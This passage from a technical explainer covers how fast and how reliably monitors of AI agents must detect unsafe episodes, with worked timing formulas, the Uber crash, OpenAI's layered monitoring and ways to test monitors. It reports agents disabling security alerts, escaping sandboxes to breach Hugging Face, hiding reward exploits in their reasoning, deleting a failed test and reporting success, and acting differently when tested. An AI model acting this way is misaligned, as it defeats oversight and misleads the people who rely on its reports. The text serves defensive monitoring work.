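Suppose the file that the agent made public contains a password, and a stranger will use the password 20 minutes later. The check takes one minute, a person needs six minutes to review the alarm, and changing the password takes two. These add up to nine minutes, which leaves 11 for the wait. A monitor that reads a complete log every 10 minutes will always be in time. If it reads the log every 30 minutes, the chance of being in time is 11/30, or 37%. For a log read every T minutes,

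P(in time) = (H − computing − review − action) / T

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

If the stranger uses the password after eight minutes, checking more often cannot help, because the other steps alone take nine. The company would need a faster review or an automatic response.

Review time also depends on the number of alarms. Suppose one person handles them all, they arrive at random, and each takes six minutes on average. If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, a standard formula from queueing theory, for review times that vary widely, gives the average wait before a review begins:

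ρ / (1 − ρ) × 6 minutes

With five alarms an hour, the reviewer is busy half the time and an alarm waits six minutes for review. With nine an hour, the wait rises to 54 minutes. An engineer who lowers the threshold to detect episodes a few seconds sooner may therefore delay the response by most of an hour.

The alarm also has to reach the reviewer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. An agent should not have permission to change the channel that carries alarms about it.

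A single episode can lead to several harms, each with a different deadline for the alarm. A stranger might open the file within seconds, use the password after 20 minutes and sell the contents a week later. An alarm at 10:20 would be too late to keep the file secret but early enough to make the password useless.

### Blocking, stopping and alerting

A blocking monitor suspends an action until the check is complete. The action cannot cause harm while it is suspended, so a slow check delays the agent but does not make the action more dangerous. A human can even review the action if the agent can wait six minutes. Blocking is the best choice for actions that take effect at once and are hard to undo, such as publishing a private file or deleting a database.

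Blocking every call until it has been checked can slow an agent considerably. If an agent makes a call every 1.53 seconds, the median in Modgil's measurements, a one-second check before each call makes the run about two-thirds longer. A rule that takes a few milliseconds to check can cover every call, but checks by a language model or a person may have to be reserved for the riskiest ones. Blocking also works only if the monitor detects the danger before the action, which is difficult when harm results from a series of calls that each look harmless.

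The system must also have a safe way to wait. An agent can leave the file private and a chatbot can hold back its text, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers another 20 metres during each second of delay.

Stopping an action that has already begun works best when harm accumulates. If harm grows steadily over an episode of length D, a stop after a delay t prevents a share of

1 − t / D

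Suppose an agent starts sending 7,200 customer records to the wrong address at one per second, which would take two hours. Stopping it after 18 minutes would protect 85% of the records, but if it sent them all in a single file, stopping it a minute after the file was sent would not protect any.

Stopping the agent can even increase the harm. If the monitor pauses the agent at 10:14:20, the agent never makes the call that would have set the file back to private at 10:14:45, and the file stays public until somebody intervenes. The response therefore has to halt the agent and restore a safe state.

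An alert sent after the action lets the agent keep working, so a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time. The alert comes too late to prevent the original exposure, but it can still limit later harm and lead someone to correct the agent before its next run.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

Vehicle engineers have a standard way to set this kind of deadline. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A mechanism that is meant to prevent the event must satisfy

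fault detection time + fault reaction time < FTTI

Suppose a faulty steering motor starts to turn the wheels, and after 100 milliseconds the driver can no longer correct the car's course. A self-test runs every 20 milliseconds, and the controller switches off the motor after three failed tests in a row. If the fault occurs just after a test, confirming it takes 60 milliseconds. Switching off the motor takes another 30, for a total of 90. Requiring a fourth failed test would raise the total to 110 milliseconds, which is too late. The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), here 100 milliseconds, therefore limits how many failed tests in a row a persistence rule can require.

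The interval depends on the hazard and the situation, not on the monitor, so engineers can estimate it before they choose a monitor. For a car, they can base much of the estimate on the laws of motion. They rarely have such a firm basis for an AI agent, because the interval may depend on when a stranger finds a link or how quickly the agent generates its next step.

The standard measures the interval from a fault, meaning an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. A car can also enter a dangerous situation while all its components work as designed, and the same calculation then applies from when the danger begins.

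### The last 5.6 seconds before the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the driving system detected. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

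| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
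| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of that type of object. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman steadily crossing the road as a series of new objects, many of them apparently stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

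The same weakness could affect a monitor for AI agents. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only after three flags in a row for the same type of harm. If it labels three successive steps "customer data leak", "password leak" and "customer data leak", the count restarts each time and no alarm follows. Counting all leaks together would avoid this.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression, to give it time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, as it planned to slow the car gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and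 the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Action suppression had the same purpose as a persistence rule, but the car kept moving while the system waited. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second wait began and had covered about 19 of those metres when it ended.

Braking immediately would probably not have stopped the car in time. Uber's system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, even if the brakes reach full force instantly. The system also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation with both limits gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph if braking had begun 1.2 seconds before the crash.

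By the same calculation, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop completely. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the system had roughly 3.4 seconds to recognise the danger, but it took 4.4. Most of the lost time came before the one-second delay, while the system kept changing its classification of her.

Slowing the car might have been enough to avoid the woman. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The simulated system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because it slowed enough for her to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors. Still, Volvo's system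 would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's detected the emergency, which shows that preventing harm depends heavily on the response as well as the detection.

The crash had other causes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

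Uber later removed action suppression, allowed braking force to build up faster, and made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without action suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is limited evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, the speed at which it had tested before.

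### OpenAI's four layers

An agent that tries to break into a computer network may need hours, which leaves time for slower and more thorough checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers. The system resembles the cascades described earlier, but its later layers also investigate what happened. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explain what each layer does.

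| Layer | What it does | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Flag suspicious patterns in the model's activations, with many false alarms | On monitored traffic other than frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use |
| 1. Reviewer model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | On traffic the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest; on frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work |
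| 2. Investigating agent | Reconstructs events, reads the full history and can run code in isolation | When the reviewer flags something |
| 3. Automated investigation | Compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records | On sensitive workloads, before deciding whether to alert a person |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer model.

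The checks at summaries are useful because an agent replaces earlier text with a summary when its context fills up, and the summary may leave out a brief unsafe step. According to Diario TI, the reviewer model has the same context that the agent had when it acted. A check at this point can therefore examine the step before the summary replaces it.

A check at the end of a turn can find an episode that began and ended within the turn, but the alarm may come late. If a turn lasts three hours and the unsafe call comes after ten minutes, the alarm comes 2 hours and 50 minutes after the call, unless the agent summarises its work sooner. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for frontier reinforcement learning and Codex, which would limit the delay however long the turn lasts.

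When paging is enabled, high-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Adding a 30-minute wait brings the delay before a responder receives the page to 45 minutes, not counting the time the reviewer model takes. An agent that makes a call every 1.53 seconds could make more than 1,700 calls in that time. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically, so the initial stop doesn't have to wait for human review.

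### Thirty minutes from when?

OpenAI already had a 30-minute figure in March 2026, but for a different interval, the time between an agent finishing its work and a monitor reviewing it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the work of internal coding agents within that time. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) also describes the review as taking place after a session ended, with suspicious cases then going to people.

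Suppose a session lasts six hours and the agent does something unsafe after ten minutes. Under the March system, the review might come as late as 6 hours and 20 minutes after the unsafe act. With checks every 30 minutes, the wait is at most 30 minutes. In a five-minute session, the wait under the March system would be at most 35 minutes, so the change matters most for long sessions, where an agent also has the most time to build on an unsafe step.

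### Why not block everything?

OpenAI lets training continue while its monitors investigate. According to NDTV Profit, this avoids holding up training for every investigation and gives the model less incentive to hide misconduct. OpenAI had seen agents keep exploiting flaws in the reward while hiding this in their reasoning, so when a monitor flags a training sample, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training.

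OpenAI notes that blocking safeguards also limit what it can learn about how models would act without them. It uses flags raised during training to investigate emerging behaviour and to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run.

These are good reasons not to punish or interrupt every suspicious step, but they depend on something else containing the agent during the investigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, relies on sandboxes, which are isolated environments, to do this during research. For models in internal use, it emphasises alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour. A slow alarm may be acceptable while a sandbox holds, but the time budget for preventing harm starts to run if the agent escapes.

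OpenAI's monitoring of selected external deployments does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, NDTV Profit reports. Where the system supports automatic intervention, it can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. How soon someone reviews an alert then depends on the customer, and an overnight alert may wait until morning if nobody is on duty.

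### The Hugging Face replay

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during that evaluation, according to Diario TI, so making them faster would have made no difference.

OpenAI strengthened the system, then replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the monitors switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. In the original incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that the warning would have given responders "time to interrupt the activity".

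The alarm came too late to prevent the escape but long before the breach. Even if responders had needed five hours to understand the alert and another hour to shut down the agents, they would have finished a full day before the breach. Cutting the detection delay from 30 minutes to one minute would have done little more to prevent this breach.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. The company also knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, so the result may be better than it would be for an unfamiliar attack. The replay measured when an alarm would come, but it didn't test how people would respond in a real emergency. The agents' actions were also fixed, and agents that worked faster or reacted to an attempt to stop them could leave responders much less than 30 hours.

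OpenAI has since extended its coverage. The Tribune reports that the system monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship when released in September 2026. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

### The September escape

In a real escape in September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag the breach, and that a responder started to review the case three minutes after that, before the run had ended. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according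 to The Tribune.

This is better evidence than the replay because the monitors and the responder were working during an actual incident. It shows that human review can begin within 18 minutes of an escape. However, it is a single case that the monitors caught, and such an account would not include any escapes they missed. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

The eighteen minutes also cover only the time until the review began. The responder still had to understand the alert and act on it. A response on that timescale would be fast enough to prevent a break-in that takes a day, but too slow to stop a model from sending a password to an outside server in its first minute online.

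### Two hours at Meta

The data exposure at Meta that Srikumar and Nguyen mention lasted two hours. Suppose Meta had used a monitor with the timings OpenAI describes: a check every 30 minutes, up to 15 minutes for the page, and three minutes until the review begins. If closing off the data took another five minutes, the exposure would have lasted at most 53 minutes and 38 on average, plus the computing time.

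If the monitor had recognised the exposure, ending it after 38 minutes would have shortened it by 56% to 68%. The reduction in harm could be much smaller or larger. Ending it then would have kept nothing secret if a script had copied everything in the first minute, but would have prevented all harm if nobody had noticed the data until the second hour. Only a check before the data became accessible would have protected it in both cases.

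### Which harms can each delay prevent?

The table gives examples, assuming that the monitor recognises the danger and the response works.

| Response takes effect | Harm it can prevent | Harm it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | A private file becomes public, or an agent deletes a database | Harm from earlier actions that looked safe |
| Within a second | A collision that the car still has room to avoid | A collision when the car is already too close |
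| Within a minute | Most of a data transfer that lasts for hours | Theft of a password that a stranger finds within 20 seconds |
| Within an hour | A break-in that takes a day to prepare | The escape that made the break-in possible |
| After the session or the next day | A repeat of the episode, or later use of a password that is still valid | Anything the agent completed during the session |

An engineer can use the time budget to work out how often a monitor must check. The longest acceptable interval between checks is the shortest time in which the harm could occur, minus the time needed for computing, review and action. If a break-in could happen six hours after an escape, and computing, review and action take two hours in total, the monitor has to check at least every four hours. Checking every 30 minutes would leave a margin of three and a half hours for a slow reviewer or a faster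 agent.

A stranger may find the public file within seconds, so even an immediate alarm comes too late if a person has to review it. An automatic response might make the file private again within a second or two, but a stranger's program could still reach it first. Only blocking the call that would make the file public is sure to keep it secret.

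## How can a monitor be tested for conditions that last only briefly?

A time budget is useful only if the monitor recognises the danger. Testing whether it recognises brief episodes requires care, because missing them barely lowers the usual measures of accuracy.

Suppose an engineer tests a monitor on one million steps of agent activity, which include ten unsafe episodes of 1,000 steps each and 100 of 10 steps each. The monitor flags every step of the long episodes, misses all the short ones and raises no false alarms.

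| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 999,000 / 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Recall per step | 10,000 / 11,000 | 90.9% |
| Recall per episode | 10 / 110 | 9.1% |

Accuracy per step is the least informative of the three, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 98.9%. Recall per step counts each long episode 100 times as heavily as a short one. This weighting makes sense if harm grows with an episode's length, but not if a stranger needs only a moment to copy a password.

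### Counting episodes instead of steps

Recall per episode is the number of episodes caught divided by the number that occurred. A sensible rule is to count an episode as caught only if the alarm fires between the start of the episode and the deadline set by the time budget. The engineer should also reset the monitor after each episode, or an alarm that stays on after the first will seem to catch the second.

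False alarms per operating hour is the number of separate false alarms divided by the hours of safe operation. Several flags in a row count as one alarm, because a reviewer deals with them together. This measure is harder to misread than a rate per step. If an agent makes a call every 1.53 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per call can mean 2.4 false alarms an hour, or 240 an hour for a company running 100 such agents.

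For detection delay, the engineer can plot the share of all episodes that the monitor has caught within t steps of their start:

F(t) = episodes caught within t steps / all episodes

F(t), the share of all episodes caught within t steps, includes missed episodes in its denominator. Suppose a monitor catches seven of ten episodes, with delays of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 40 steps. F(t) is 50% at three steps, 60% at five and 70% at 40, where it stays. The average delay of the seven is 7.7 steps. If a new version misses the episode that was caught after 40 steps, the average falls to 2.3, although the monitor has become worse. F(t) shows the loss because it now stops at 60%.

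### A test with inserted episodes

Real unsafe episodes are scarce, and nobody knows how many a log contains. An engineer can get around both problems by inserting episodes into safe runs:

1. Collect 400 recorded runs of 10,000 calls each and check that they are safe.
2. Insert one unsafe episode at a random position in each run, using lengths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 calls for 100 runs each.
3. Apply the monitor to the original runs and set its threshold to produce a chosen number of false alarms per hour.
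4. Apply it to the altered runs and plot recall against episode length.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other false-alarm rates.

The test should insert the same kind of harm at every length, such as a private file being made public for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 calls. Otherwise, differences in detection rate may come from some harms being easier to recognise rather than from how long they last. The rest of the record must also be consistent with the inserted episode, so any call that reads the file's sharing setting during the episode must return "public".

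When an engineer inserts unsafe passages into a run to test a monitor, the monitor may react to the abrupt joins rather than to the unsafe content. To check for this, the engineer can also insert harmless passages of the same lengths from other runs and count the alarms they cause.

The table gives invented results for two monitors. The first averages its scores over many calls. The second checks each call separately but detects only some ways of publishing a file. Each cell shows how many of 100 episodes the monitor caught.

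| Episode length | Averaging, 1 false alarm per 100 hours | Averaging, 1 per 10 hours | Averaging, 1 per hour | Single-call, 1 per 100 hours | Single-call, 1 per 10 hours | Single-call, 1 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 0 | 2 | 5 | 49 | 58 | 66 |
| 10 calls | 31 | 48 | 66 | 52 | 61 | 70 |
| 100 calls | 93 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 64 | 72 |
| 1,000 calls | 100 | 100 | 100 | 57 | 65 | 73 |
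| Overall recall | 56% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 62% | 70% |

At one false alarm per 10 hours, both monitors have an overall recall of 62%, but the averaging monitor catches 2% of the one-call episodes and the single-call monitor catches 58%. Lowering the averaging monitor's threshold won't fix this, because allowing ten times as many false alarms raises its recall on these episodes only to 5%. The single-call monitor misses about a third of the episodes even when they last 1,000 calls. Its rules omit some ways of publishing a file, and adding them might help.

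Overall recall also depends on the mix of episode lengths the engineer chose. If 90% of the episodes in real use last one call and 10% last 100 calls, the averaging monitor's recall is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%, and the single-call monitor's is 58.6%.

A monitor may catch some episodes by chance. At one false alarm per hour and 1.53 seconds per call, a monitor that raised alarms at random would catch 35% of the 1,000-call episodes but only 0.04% of the one-call episodes. The plot should include this chance level at each length.

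### Point adjustment

For years, researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as server loads or spacecraft measurements, scored detectors with point adjustment, a method Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags any point within an anomaly, the method counts every point in that anomaly as detected, so one lucky alert can raise the score considerably. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the rationale that one alert during an anomaly may be enough for a timely reaction. In its worked example, point adjustment raises a detector's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85.

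*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives how this overestimates a random detector. Suppose the detector flags each point with probability p, every anomaly lasts d points, and anomalies make up a share π of the series. After point adjustment,

recall = 1 − (1 − p)^d

precision = recall × π / [recall × π + p × (1 − π)]

With p = 0.5%, d = 1,000 and π = 5%, recall is 99.3%, precision is 91.3% and F1 is 0.95. Without point adjustment, the same detector has an F1 of 0.009. If the anomalies last 10 points, the adjusted F1 falls to 0.09. Point adjustment inflates a detector's score most when the benchmark's anomalies are long, and a high score on such a benchmark is not evidence that the detector can find short ones.

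According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues reported in 2022 that random scores had a higher adjusted F1 than the leading methods on most benchmark datasets, although their unadjusted F1 was the lowest. In *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), Lyu reproduced the effect on artificial data, where random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.89.

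Point adjustment also ignores timing. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives the example of an anomaly seven points long. One detector flags the first three points and another flags the fourth to sixth, and both get an adjusted recall of 1.

### The measures that replaced it

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which credits the whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) explains that K = 0 is the same as point adjustment, while K = 100 penalises a single missed point. In Lyu's check on artificial data, a random detector's score fell from 0.90 to 0.28 and then 0.18 as the requirement became stricter. Some researchers still report point-adjusted scores alongside PA%K, as *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) does, with a warning that point adjustment can overestimate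 performance.

Other measures give more credit for early detection. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes one that gives credit only for a detection within the first k points of an anomaly, and another that credits only the points from the first detection onwards. The decay function in *Evaluation Strategy* gives less credit for a later detection.

Lyu tested eleven replacement measures with detectors that had no information about where the anomalies were. The main dataset had 250 series with one anomaly each, and the median anomaly was 101 points long. Lyu counted how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. With a single attempt, a random detector did so on at most 11% of the series for any measure.

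The result changed when Lyu kept only the best of several random attempts, as a researcher might report only the best of several training runs. For affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly, the share passed 25% with the best of three attempts and reached 98% with the best of 41. For measures based on ROC curves, which compare detection with false-alarm rates, it reached 60–64%. For PA%K and most measures based on precision and recall, it stayed between 6% and 14%. Lyu recommends that researchers report single runs or disclose the number of attempts. The work is a single-author preprint, but the same problem arises with monitors for AI systems when an engineer tries 100 probes and reports the one that scores best on the test set.

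PA%K is a poor choice for first-occurrence detection because a monitor can succeed by flagging only the call that makes a file public, which may be just 1% of the episode. It is reasonable to credit such a monitor with detecting an episode after one alarm, provided that the alarm meets the deadline and all false alarms are reported. The false alarm count would show that the random detector with an adjusted F1 of 0.95 is a poor monitor, since it would raise about 12 false alarms an hour at 1.53 seconds per step.

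### What a clean result allows

Suppose a monitor catches all 100 one-call episodes in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the episodes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^100. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For n episodes without a miss,

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a monitor catches all 100 test episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3%. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such episodes a year would miss about 30. One miss in the 100 tests raises the limit to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the engineer needs 299 episodes without a miss. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

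The limit on the miss rate has to be calculated separately for each episode length. If only 25 of the 100 episodes last one call, the limit for those is 11%, even if the monitor catches all of them. Near-copies also weaken the evidence. If the engineer made the 100 episodes by changing the file names in ten originals, the monitor may catch or miss all the copies of an original together. In the worst case, the test is no more informative than one with ten episodes, and the limit is 26%.

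False-alarm rates have the same kind of limit. A monitor that runs for 1,000 safe hours without a false alarm could still average one every 333 hours.

### Insertions, replays and audits

OpenAI's description of its monitoring system lists three ways to test it: running it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. Inserting episodes, replaying incidents and auditing live traffic test different things about a monitor.

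| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted episodes | Recall and delay at each length, since the tester knows when every episode starts and ends | How often such episodes happen, or recall for kinds that nobody thought to insert |
| Replayed incidents | Whether and when the monitor would have flagged a real episode | Recall on different incidents |
| Audits of live traffic | How often recognisable episodes happen, and how many false alarms real work causes | How many episodes the auditors overlooked |

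A replay of a real incident has realistic details that an invented episode may lack, but there are few incidents to replay. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in covered only one, and by the formula above, catching one incident out of one allows a miss rate of up to 95%.

Incidents can also be used to design new tests. OpenAI built evaluations from the failures of a long-running model and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production. It recommends that tests match the length of real runs. Tests of monitors should do the same, because a one-call episode that is easy to find in a run of 20 calls may be hard to find in a run of 10,000.

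Audits of real sessions can find unsafe behaviour that nobody thought to insert into a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. An engineer could run a monitor on these sessions and measure its recall, the fraction of the known severe cases that it flags. The cases the auditors found may be easier to recognise than the ones they missed, so the monitor's recall on all severe cases could be lower.

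An audit must also include traffic that the monitor did not flag. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's random 5% checks do this because the company is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Small samples reviewed by hand are a weaker basis for an audit. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) notes that most monitoring of AI in radiology still depends on them, although they give only a partial view of performance.

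OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures too rare to appear in an audit. The agents repeatedly change the task and its environment to provoke misbehaviour. These tests can show that a failure is possible and whether the monitor would catch it, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because the agents seek out the conditions that cause it.

### Do agents behave the same way in tests?

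If an engineer uses a test task to elicit unsafe episodes from an agent, the agent may notice that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), by the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen, compares how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in similar situations in production. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the production cases came from anonymised Codex records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

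All six models did worse in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they know that someone is testing them. In their reasoning, they mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of production cases.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than knowing that it was a test. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% for attempts in which the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when the model thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its data. A model with the second belief may have ignored the warning because it took it for a planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong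 purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

According to OpenAI, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models. But its failure rate was a poor estimate of the failure rate in production. The test cases also only approximately matched the production cases, and six models are a small sample.

The gap between tests and real use could mislead an engineer in two ways. First, the test may produce more unsafe episodes than real use does, or different ones. Second, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might learn to react to remarks about being tested, which are much less common in real use. Inserting episodes from real sessions avoids the second problem if the engineer checks the reasoning for such remarks.

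A model's remarks may not reveal every case in which it recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, and may have a better understanding of how people monitor them than researchers believe.

Replaying real conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI used replays to predict a model's rates of misbehaviour before release. The model identified replays as tests about as often as it did production conversations. OpenAI also made surprisingly accurate predictions from the public WildChat logs, though these were worse for technical and agentic misbehaviour. When an agent's work is replayed, another language model has to simulate the tools' responses,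 and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the test.

### Episodes that nobody recorded

A test with inserted episodes can help estimate how many real ones a monitor has missed. As in the random review of unflagged traffic, the engineer estimates the total number of episodes of a given length by taking the number caught and dividing it by the monitor's recall for that length. Suppose both monitors in the invented example run for a month at one false alarm per 10 hours, and neither flags a one-call episode. At 95% confidence, catching none is consistent with an expected count as high as three. Dividing three by each monitor's recall gives an upper limit of about five episodes for the single-call monitor, which has a recall of 58%, and 150 for the averaging monitor, which has a recall of 2%.

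Even the limit of 150 is uncertain. The 2% recall comes from two catches in 100, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and the limit anywhere from about 40 to more than 1,000. The calculation also assumes that real episodes are as easy to recognise as the inserted ones.

Comparing what two monitors catch can provide an estimate of their recall without a test. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals, by catching some twice. Suppose one monitor catches 40 exposures, another catches 30, and 20 of these were caught by both. The second monitor caught half of the first one's exposures, so its recall is about 50% and there were about 60 exposures in total. Together the monitors caught 50, so they missed about 10.

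This works only if the monitors miss episodes independently of each other. If there were also 100 one-call exposures that neither monitor could detect, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60. Two monitors that both average over long windows tend to miss the same short episodes, so the engineer should pair monitors that work differently.

A monitor that takes periodic snapshots is more likely to catch long episodes than short ones, so the episodes it catches overstate how long episodes typically last. Suppose 100 episodes last 40 seconds and another 100 last 400 seconds. Half-hourly snapshots will catch about two of the short ones and 22 of the long ones, which makes long episodes look ten times as common. An engineer who can find out how long each caught episode lasted can correct for this by counting each short one as 45 episodes and each long one as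 4.5.

No correction works when recall is zero, because multiplying zero catches by any number still gives zero. A monitor that cannot detect one-call episodes will never find one, even with the prolonged observation that OpenAI acknowledges rare failures may require. The company in the file example would need a second source of evidence, at least for a while. It could have the storage service log every change of setting for a week and compare that log with the monitor's alarms. If the log showed 20 exposures and the monitor had flagged one, the monitor's recall would be about 5%, and the company would know when each of the 19 missed exposures started and how long it lasted.
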